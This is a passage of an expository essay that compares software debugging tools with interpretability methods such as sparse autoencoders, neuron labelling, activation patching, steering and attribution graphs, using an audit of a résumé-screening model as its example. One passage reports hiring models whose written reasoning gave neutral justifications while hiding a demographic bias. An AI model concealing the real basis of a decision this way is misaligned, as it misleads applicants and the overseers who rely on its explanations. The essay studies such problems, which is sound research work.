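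A label based on what activates a part can also miss what the part does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The two questions have little in common, so someone who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic, even though its effect on the output is simple.

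### How stable are the features?

A compiler gives a variable the same name every time, but sparse autoencoders do not reliably find the same features to name. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random numbers used to initialize them. With a dictionary of 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in both runs. Designs that keep a fixed number of features were less consistent than those that use a sparsity penalty. Two auditors who each trained an autoencoder on the résumé model could therefore get substantially different lists of what it represents without either making a mistake. The features can still be useful, just as two maps can divide a city into different districts and both be accurate. But a feature's absence from a list is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

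The size of the dictionary also changes the features. In a small dictionary, one feature might cover all career gaps, while a larger one might have separate features for parental leave, illness and travel. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is harmless when the general feature stays active alongside the specific ones, but sometimes a specific feature replaces it, and the general feature then misses cases that its label covers. Larger dictionaries also don't necessarily find the most basic parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a second autoencoder, trained on the directions found by the first, that broke down a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. An auditor has to choose a level of detail, as a programmer does when deciding whether to look at a whole patient record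 or its individual fields, but in a program someone has already defined the fields.

Even a perfectly labelled dictionary would not describe the part of the computation it fails to reproduce. When researchers replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions get worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at just one layer typically made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that most papers hid the problem by reporting the increase in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is far worse, because improvements take much more computing power as the loss falls. Leo Gao, who has also worked on sparse autoencoders, broadly agreed, but added that how well people can explain the features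 matters as well as how well they rebuild the activations. These estimates are from 2024 and newer autoencoders may do better, but the general problem remains.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random and which have therefore learned nothing. In experiments they cite, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automatic labels for features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The title *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran.

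The text that goes into a random network has structure, and some of that structure survives being multiplied by random numbers. A feature can therefore be active whenever the word "nurse" appears, and deserve the label "nurse", in a network that does nothing useful with the word. So a label that predicts activations very well can still fail to describe anything the network learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. For the career-gap feature, this would mean repeating the whole procedure on a random version of the résumé model and checking whether changing the feature changes the score.

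Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in practical tests. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, they do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts in a model and change its behaviour. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that they consistently fail to remove polysemanticity even when they reconstruct the activations well. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that by December 2025 it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards methods that help with specific safety problems.

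### Are neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had gone wrong much earlier. He had helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition and now thinks he and others misread it. The key example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata says no later part of the network reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. The neuron for cats and cars also has a more ordinary explanation, since it seems to respond to a V shape that both have.

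Cammarata argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons because of the network's design and weak tools for examining it, not because of superposition. After he retrained the network with more modern design choices, but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. Superposition predicts that they would instead have combined unrelated concepts. These experiments are probably the best evidence in the essay, because he changed the supposed cause and observed the result. They concern an image network, though, and whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is partly a matter of judgement.

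For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used older tools on an older model.

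Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this expansion to related patterns recursive generalization. Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see a single idea that expanded, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Another neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages and steam engines, so its number of jobs depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. Cammarata says the percentages depend on such thresholds and are only a rough guide. This is a serious limitation for an auditor. A neuron that responds strongly to prison sentences and weakly to career gaps might count as having one main job and a minor related one, and the minor one could be what the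 auditor is looking for.

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Cammarata. It tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in three ways. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

To find out how many neurons matter at a time, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If this result is right, an explanation of one answer can ignore most of the neurons.

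They then traced which earlier parts of the network activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their influence. Some were polysemantic. Even a neuron with a clear main role can have a rare second one; for example, a neuron for Colorado also had a tornado mode. Rare modes have little effect on an average over ordinary text, but many of the faults an auditor cares about are also rare.

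AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that read only a description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This last test is particularly convincing because a vague description would give the agents little help in writing such text.

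Even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages an auditor finds by using a description to search a large set of documents can be wrong. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time both when a neuron fires and when it does not, and the neuron fires in 100 out of 10,000 résumé passages. The judge will correctly pick out 95 of those passages but will also pick out 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its selections will be right. An auditor with access to the model can avoid this problem by measuring the activations directly and using the description only to interpret them.

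### Replies to Goodfire

The most direct test of Goodfire's claims so far covers only the number of neurons that matter. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if their loss was to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, which fits Goodfire's picture. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it dropped from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still went up:

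| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model would need about 286 million neuron activations for a thousand-token résumé, not counting the ones that hardly matter. Accurate names would help a reader understand any one of these activations, but nobody could read them all. Programmers using a debugger avoid this problem because they can usually inspect a few variables and ignore the rest.

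inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token in the model it tested. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although it could have stayed within the same loss with 12% if all of them had competed for a place. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, and has only announced a test of the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The results are useful corrections, then, but they don't show that Goodfire's labels are wrong.

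Research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, outside Goodfire, gives some support for naming individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, and that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so an auditor who finds one well-named neuron has probably not found the whole cause of a decision.

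In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tried using neurons to detect harmful text without any extra training. The neurons they chose using automatic descriptions and similar evidence generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The names were evidently good enough to find relevant neurons, but not to replace specialised training.

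Other researchers were sceptical of the October essay. Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. All three were responding before the November paper supplied a fuller set of tests, which somewhat weakens Potts's objection in particular. Hilton's is less affected, because naming neurons one at a time does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges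 that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Part of the dispute may come from people looking at different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that features probably overlap in the residual stream, the shared memory that all the layers use, but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons reading from it and writing to it, so it needs compression more, and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Goodfire could be correct that neurons are good units to name, while researchers who study the residual stream would still need something like a sparse autoencoder. A neuron can also have several jobs without any superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. This happens, for example, when a network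 stores features along directions that do not overlap but also do not line up with its neurons.

Names that work on ordinary text may also fail on unusual inputs, where they matter most. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for studying networks this way was to explain unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions mostly predict what neurons do in text similar to the text the descriptions were based on. An auditor of the résumé model should therefore collect résumés with and without career gaps, including some odd ones, and test whether the neuron or feature labelled "career gaps" responds to them as its name suggests. This requires access to the model and someone to run it, but a recruiter could choose the résumés and judge the results. Even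 if the label passes, the auditor will know only that the model registers career gaps, which it could do without lowering anyone's score.

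## Can a network be paused, altered and run again?

To find out whether the career-gap feature affects anyone's score, an auditor has to change it and see what happens. Programmers run the same kind of experiment with a debugger. They could stop the hospital's program just before the division, set `count` to 31 by hand and let it continue. The program would no longer crash, but it would report an average wait of zero minutes, because it had discarded the waiting times along with the visits.

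### Breakpoints

Suppose a programmer wants to stop `adder2` at the addition, which consists of the bytes `83 c0 02` at address `400530`. On the x86 processors in most desktop computers, the debugger saves the first byte and replaces it with `cc`. This one-byte instruction, called a trap, makes the processor hand control to the operating system, which suspends the program and notifies the debugger.

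The programmer can now read 40 from the register `eax` and change it to 50. To continue, the debugger puts `83` back, resets the instruction pointer to `400530` and lets the processor run that one instruction, after which `eax` holds 52. The debugger then writes `cc` again so the program stops there next time.

### Recording a failure

A breakpoint is useless if the failure doesn't happen again while the programmer is watching. Some failures depend on timing, or on data that has since changed. A tool called rr, which began at Mozilla, deals with this by recording a program's run on Linux and repeating it exactly.

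rr doesn't save every step. As O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain, a processor that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will almost always do the same thing. rr therefore saves only what comes in from outside, such as the contents of files, and the moments when the operating system interrupted the program. Many programs also have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and whose relative timing varies. rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switched between them. During replay, the program's own instructions run again on the recorded inputs and produce the same values in memory.

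In four of five tests, recording made programs take about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The fifth, a job that normally spreads its work over several processor cores, took nearly eight times as long. Recording lets programmers set breakpoints in a run that has already happened. For example, *OmniLink* (2026) describes a tool for checking multithreaded programs. When the tool found a faulty run, its developers replayed the recording with a breakpoint that took effect only at the suspicious operation's timestamp, which let them inspect values missing from the original log.

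Such slowdowns are too expensive for a company with many thousands of busy servers. *Reverse debugging at scale*, from Facebook (now Meta), describes a way to reconstruct what a program did before a crash without rerunning it. Intel processors can keep a compressed record of which way a program went at each branch. The servers store this record continuously in a fixed amount of memory, where new data overwrites old. When a program crashes, a collector saves what remains of the record, and a debugger later combines it with the machine code to reconstruct the instructions that ran. An engineer can then step backwards from the crash. Because the record consists mainly of branches, it shows the path the program took much better than the values it held along the way.

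### Replaying a network

A language model is in one respect easier to replay than the hospital's program, because it doesn't read files, check the time or wait for other programs while it processes a text. Its activations depend only on the weights and the tokens, so anyone who has both can recompute them all without having saved any. The software usually picks each new token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a rerun may give a different answer. An auditor can avoid this problem by saving the original answer and running the model on the résumé and the answer together.

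The recomputed values may still differ slightly from the originals. Users had long noticed that models gave varying answers even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced this mainly to rounding. Computers store these values with limited digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

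For a given set of requests, the order of the additions is fixed, so a server that receives exactly the same set twice will produce the same numbers twice. But servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size, so an applicant's result can depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, which may change everything after it. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, but only one after Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of graphics processors matter, and that the problem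 is especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the order can reduce the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%. The paper's own method processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size, so that the software always divides up the sums in the same way. It was 15–324% faster than fixing the order everywhere, but it guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may explain why deterministic operation is largely confined to debugging and verification. The company that scored the résumés probably doesn't run its model deterministically, so an auditor who reruns a borderline résumé could get a different decision from the one the applicant received.

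### Hooks and LM-Debugger

Researchers usually attach a hook to a network rather than pausing it the way a debugger pauses a program. A hook is a short function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. It receives that part's activations and can either save them or return different numbers for the rest of the network to use.

TransformerLens, a popular library for this, drew on an internal Anthropic tool called Garçon, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. TransformerLens gives every place where a hook can go a name, such as `blocks.20.mlp.hook_post`. The name is more like an address than a variable name, since it specifies where the activations are but not what they represent. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) combines a similar library with a shared service that runs large open-weight models for researchers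 who lack the hardware themselves.

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is an early visual interface to OpenAI's GPT-2 models. A user types some text and sees the model's top candidates for the next token after each layer. For "This book is for", the top candidates in the early layers were words about purpose, such as "sale", and those in the later layers were words for readers, such as "beginners". The interface also lists the ten neurons that contribute most in each layer, along with the tokens they promote. Users can search for neurons by keyword, name them, and switch them on or off.

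Geva and colleagues altered GPT-2 as it continued the text "My wife is working as a". Without the change, the model most often produced "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". They searched for neurons related to software and switched on two, only 0.002% of the total, by setting each as high as the strongest neuron in its layer. The top continuations became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". Because the neurons were set so high, the result shows that they can push the model towards software jobs, but not why it originally produced "nurse".

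Most later tools have been programming libraries, which suit researchers best. One exception is *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), a visual interface that traces a prediction back to individual attention heads and neurons and hides the parts of the model that did not matter for it. It is still meant for researchers and practitioners.

### Patching one résumé into another

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. It resembles typing in a new value at a breakpoint, except that the value comes from a real run of the same network.

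Suppose two résumés differ only in a career gap. Both applicants left a job in March 2023, but one started the next job in April 2023 and the other in April 2024. The auditor asks the model whether to interview each applicant, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". The auditor measures the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the output score for "Yes" minus the output score for "No".

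Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the three runs that the method needs. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| Run | Résumé | Change to the activations | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No gap | None | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | Gap | None | 1.0 |
| Patched | Gap | One attention head's output comes from the clean run | 2.5 |

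The gap costs the applicant 2.0. To find out how much of this the patch restores, the auditor calculates a normalised score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full difference. Here, restoring one head's output recovers three-quarters of the difference caused by the gap. This gives the auditor evidence that information passing through this head affects the decision.

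The second applicant has a career gap but also one year less experience, and the head may be responding to either, so the score does not establish that it represents career gaps. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method finds the components that process whatever differs between the two texts, and that its results hold only for texts like those tested. The auditor could check with a third résumé that shows one year less experience but no gap.

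A high score can also be trivial. Patching the vector for the year "2024" before the first layer would give a score of exactly 1, because the patch turns one résumé into the other.

The patching score also doesn't show that the head is necessary. To test that, the auditor has to patch in the opposite direction, putting the head's output from the gap résumé into the run without a gap. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both respond to the gap, and the model lowers the résumé's score if either one does. Restoring one head has no effect because the other still lowers the résumé's score, so each head gets a patching score of 0. In the opposite direction, patching either head lowers the résumé's score, so the auditor finds both. If instead the model lowers the résumé's score only when both heads respond, restoring either one brings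 the score back up, but patching just one in the opposite direction changes nothing.

The number also depends on how the auditor measures the output. If "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, the logit differences above correspond to probabilities of "Yes" of about 95%, 73% and 92%. Applying the same formula to these probabilities gives 0.87 instead of 0.75. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because using probabilities can hide parts of the network that work against the answer.

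They also compared two ways of corrupting the text. In GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject of a factual question made a group of layers look two to five times as important as swapping in another subject did. They suspect the noise disrupts the network's normal operation, and recommend swapping the subject instead.

Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. A patched logit difference of 3.4 would score 1.2. If the clean and corrupted results are nearly equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and even a tiny change can produce a huge score. An auditor should therefore always look at the original clean, corrupted and patched results.

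### When other parts compensate

Ablation means removing a part's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many texts. It requires only one run, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they generally prefer patching.

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant because later parts of the network change in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Part of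 the effect, possibly 30%, came from a step that rescales the whole vector, so that removing one contribution makes the others larger.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that there is a single explanation after all. On this account, the compensating parts oppose the original part all the time, rather than switching on when something breaks, and removing the original part also removes the cause of their opposition.

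To test this, they had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed their activations gradually. The strength λ was 1 at the normal value, −1 at the value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. A backup that switches on in an emergency should contribute a constant amount until the signal becomes weak, and then jump. The contributions of later parts were close to a straight line instead:

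contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths quite well.

This is good evidence against emergency backups in this task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output involved words for truth or falsity. However, they also found counterweights in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit. In their main task, the rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, so the causes may well differ between tasks.

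Suppose a neuron in the résumé model lowers an applicant's logit difference by 2.0 and a counterweight adds back 1.4. Removing the neuron removes both effects, so the logit difference rises by only 0.6. That is the right figure for an auditor who wants to know what removing the neuron would do for the applicant, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the neuron plays only a small part in how the model treats gaps.

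### Activations the model never produces

When the programmer set `count` to 31, the program was in a state that no real day at the clinic would produce, with 31 patients and no waiting time. Intervening on a network can also put it in a state that no real input would produce, and this is harder to notice.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, and one text gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first text with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1). This point is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle, so the combination never occurs normally even though each value does. Grant and colleagues also found that three common types of intervention,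 including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, moved real models' activations away from their natural range.

A patch that produces unusual activations is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. It is a serious problem if the activations trigger a pathway that normal texts never use, particularly when that pathway produces the result the researcher expected. An auditor might patch the "career gap" neuron, see the score rise, and take this as confirmation, even though the score rose for a reason that applies to no real applicant.

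Software can flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, first measures the normal range of each part's activations. It then flags patches that fall well outside this range, and marks them as potentially misleading if they produce at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This is a sensible warning, but a large effect from an unusual activation can still be genuine.

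### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers often compute *v* as the difference between the average activations for texts that have some property and for texts that lack it.

A method closely related to steering has already worked in résumé screening. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several models decide whom to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of company culture, interview rates for otherwise matching candidates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the models were instructed not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal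 the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then used a separate set of artificial texts to find directions for race and gender, and set the activations along them to the midpoint between the groups for every résumé. If activations along the gender direction averaged 4 for men and 2 for women, everyone would get 3. In the open models where they could do this, the differences usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. When they set the activations to zero instead, some models, such as Gemma-3, stopped giving valid answers. The midpoint was less disruptive, presumably because it stays closer to the activations the model normally produces.

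Steering in general is less reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that steering has a strong effect on some inputs but no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The typical change was a modest 0.20–0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions of the same kind changed scores by only about 0.007. The effect of one behaviour on another often differed from the reverse effect. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between the two directions cannot predict this difference, because it is the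 same whichever behaviour the researcher steers. Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a change would spread through later layers, and for 68–78% of major side effects they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease.

Prompting a model may work better than changing its activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method made the models express a chosen concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions failed where changing the activations succeeded, but their task was different. Prompting may work well for adding a theme to an answer but poorly for making a model disregard part of the text it is given.

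### Sliders and buttons for non-specialists

A designer could put any of these operations behind a slider marked "career gap", and a rejected applicant could move it without knowing what an activation is. Interpreting the result would be much harder. If the score stayed the same, the gap might not matter, another part of the network might also carry the information, or another part might have offset most of the change. If the score rose, the slider might also have changed how the model judged the applicant's experience. The designer could reduce these problems by limiting the slider to values that occur with real résumés and by showing the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. User studies would need to test whether people judge a model better with such controls.

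A button that removes the gap from the résumé's text and runs the model again would be more trustworthy, because what it does is easy to understand and the altered résumé is one the model could really receive. LIT, a tool listed in the *Primer*, already supports comparisons of this kind. The button needs only permission to run the model, not access to its activations, but the result doesn't show how the model reached its decision or how to repair the model.

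Adjusting a direction inside the network is most useful when nobody can edit the text cleanly. Karvonen and Marks found that models became biased when a résumé mentioned a historically Black college. Deleting the college would also remove information about the applicant's background that an employer may legitimately consider. Setting the race direction to its midpoint leaves the college on the résumé, but a specialist would first have to find the direction and check that adjusting it works.

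A recruiter could do a useful part of the career-gap audit with the button alone. They could take 200 résumés with gaps, remove the gap from each without changing the total experience, and count how many decisions change. They should also rerun the original résumés, because some decisions may change even when the résumé doesn't. If removing the gap changes 30 decisions from "No" to "Yes" and a plain rerun changes only two, the company has a problem, whichever neurons are responsible.

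## Can an answer be traced back to its causes?

A recruiter who finds that removing career gaps changes 30 of a hiring model's rejections to interviews knows that the model penalises gaps. To correct the model, the company's engineers also need to know how a gap leads to a rejection, or what in the model's training caused this. Programmers similarly ask which steps led to a failure and which change to the source code introduced it. They can often answer both questions from records, because programs can log their steps as they run and programmers save old versions of the code.

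### Stack traces

When one function calls another, the program saves the address where the first function should resume. The saved addresses pile up in an area of memory called the stack. After a crash, a debugger reads them and prints a stack trace, which for the hospital's program might look like this:

```
average_wait     line 52
print_clinic     line 31
main             line 12
```

The program stopped at line 52, in `average_wait`. `print_clinic` had called `average_wait` from line 31, and `main` had called `print_clinic` from line 12. The debugger can read all of this directly, because the program stores the addresses it needs to continue.

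But a stack trace lists only functions that have not finished. The function that discarded the 31 visits had already finished, so it isn't listed, although it is closer to the cause than any function that is.

### Dapper

A stack trace also covers only one program. At Google, a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) report in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* that even the company's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a search was slow. Google built Dapper to follow a single request across all these machines.

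Dapper gives each request a trace ID, which is a random number. It records each piece of work done for the request as a "span", with its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that asked for the work. If the hospital and the clinic both used Dapper, the nightly report might produce these records:

| Trace ID | Span ID | Parent | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 | 1 | – | Hospital program prepares the report |
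| 7001 | 2 | 1 | Visits server collects the day's visits |
| 7001 | 3 | 2 | Eye clinic's server sends its visits |

Every message from one machine to another carries the trace ID and the sender's span ID, so the receiving machine can record which span caused its work. Dapper later gathers the records marked 7001 and arranges them into a tree. Most of Google's programmers did not have to change their code, because Dapper's developers built the tracing into a few libraries that nearly all of them already used.

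Some earlier tools used only the messages, and inferred statistically which ones belonged together. Sigelman and colleagues note that this works on unmodified software but needs more data and is less precise than recording the links while the program runs, as Dapper does.

When Dapper traced every request on a web search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer. Tracing one request in 16 added 2.1%, and tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first production version of Dapper therefore sampled one request in 1,024. That is enough for a busy service, where anything important happens thousands of times, but a nightly report would be traced only about once every three years. Google was introducing higher sampling rates for quieter services when the Dapper paper came out.

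Recorded links can still be misleading. If a server handles several requests in one batch, Dapper may attribute all the work to one of them. A request can also be slow because it waited behind others in a queue, but its own trace doesn't show that. Sigelman and colleagues found that Dapper was effective at locating the slow part of a system but not always enough to explain why it was slow.

An auditor of a neural network can recompute the activations later and so doesn't need to sample. The auditor has no equivalent of the parent column in a software trace, which shows what triggered each operation. Software could log every multiplication, but the log would list billions of operations on unnamed numbers, with nothing to indicate which of them mattered.

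### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace a model's answer back to its causes. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on it and the likely outputs. The arrows between them, called edges, are estimates of how much each node contributed to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the version that many later studies build on and tried it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's public models at the time.

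The method relies on transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. Instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what will come out, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

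*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁,₃ *a*₁ + *W*₂,₃ *a*₂ + *W*₃,₃ *a*₃

Here *a*₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and *W*₁,₃ is the grid of weights that turns them into a contribution to layer 3. Connecting layers directly in this way makes graphs shorter. For a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. But the original network may go through some of the steps that the shorter graph leaves out.

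Replacing the MLPs with the transcoders produces a "replacement model". The largest one for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Still, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction.

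The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model to each prompt. They run the original model and save its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They hold these fixed, along with the numbers the network uses to rescale its vectors. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. This match doesn't show that the transcoders are accurate because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss.

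With the attention patterns fixed, the size of an edge is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source × connection strength

The connection strength is how much the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by 1, counting only routes that do not pass through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

### A three-node graph

Suppose a graph for one rejected résumé has three nodes: a feature for career gaps, a feature for unreliable workers, and the model's preference for "No" over "Yes". With invented numbers, the edges might be:

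| Source | Target | Source's activation | Connection strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | Unreliable worker | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Career gap | "No" | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Unreliable worker | "No" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

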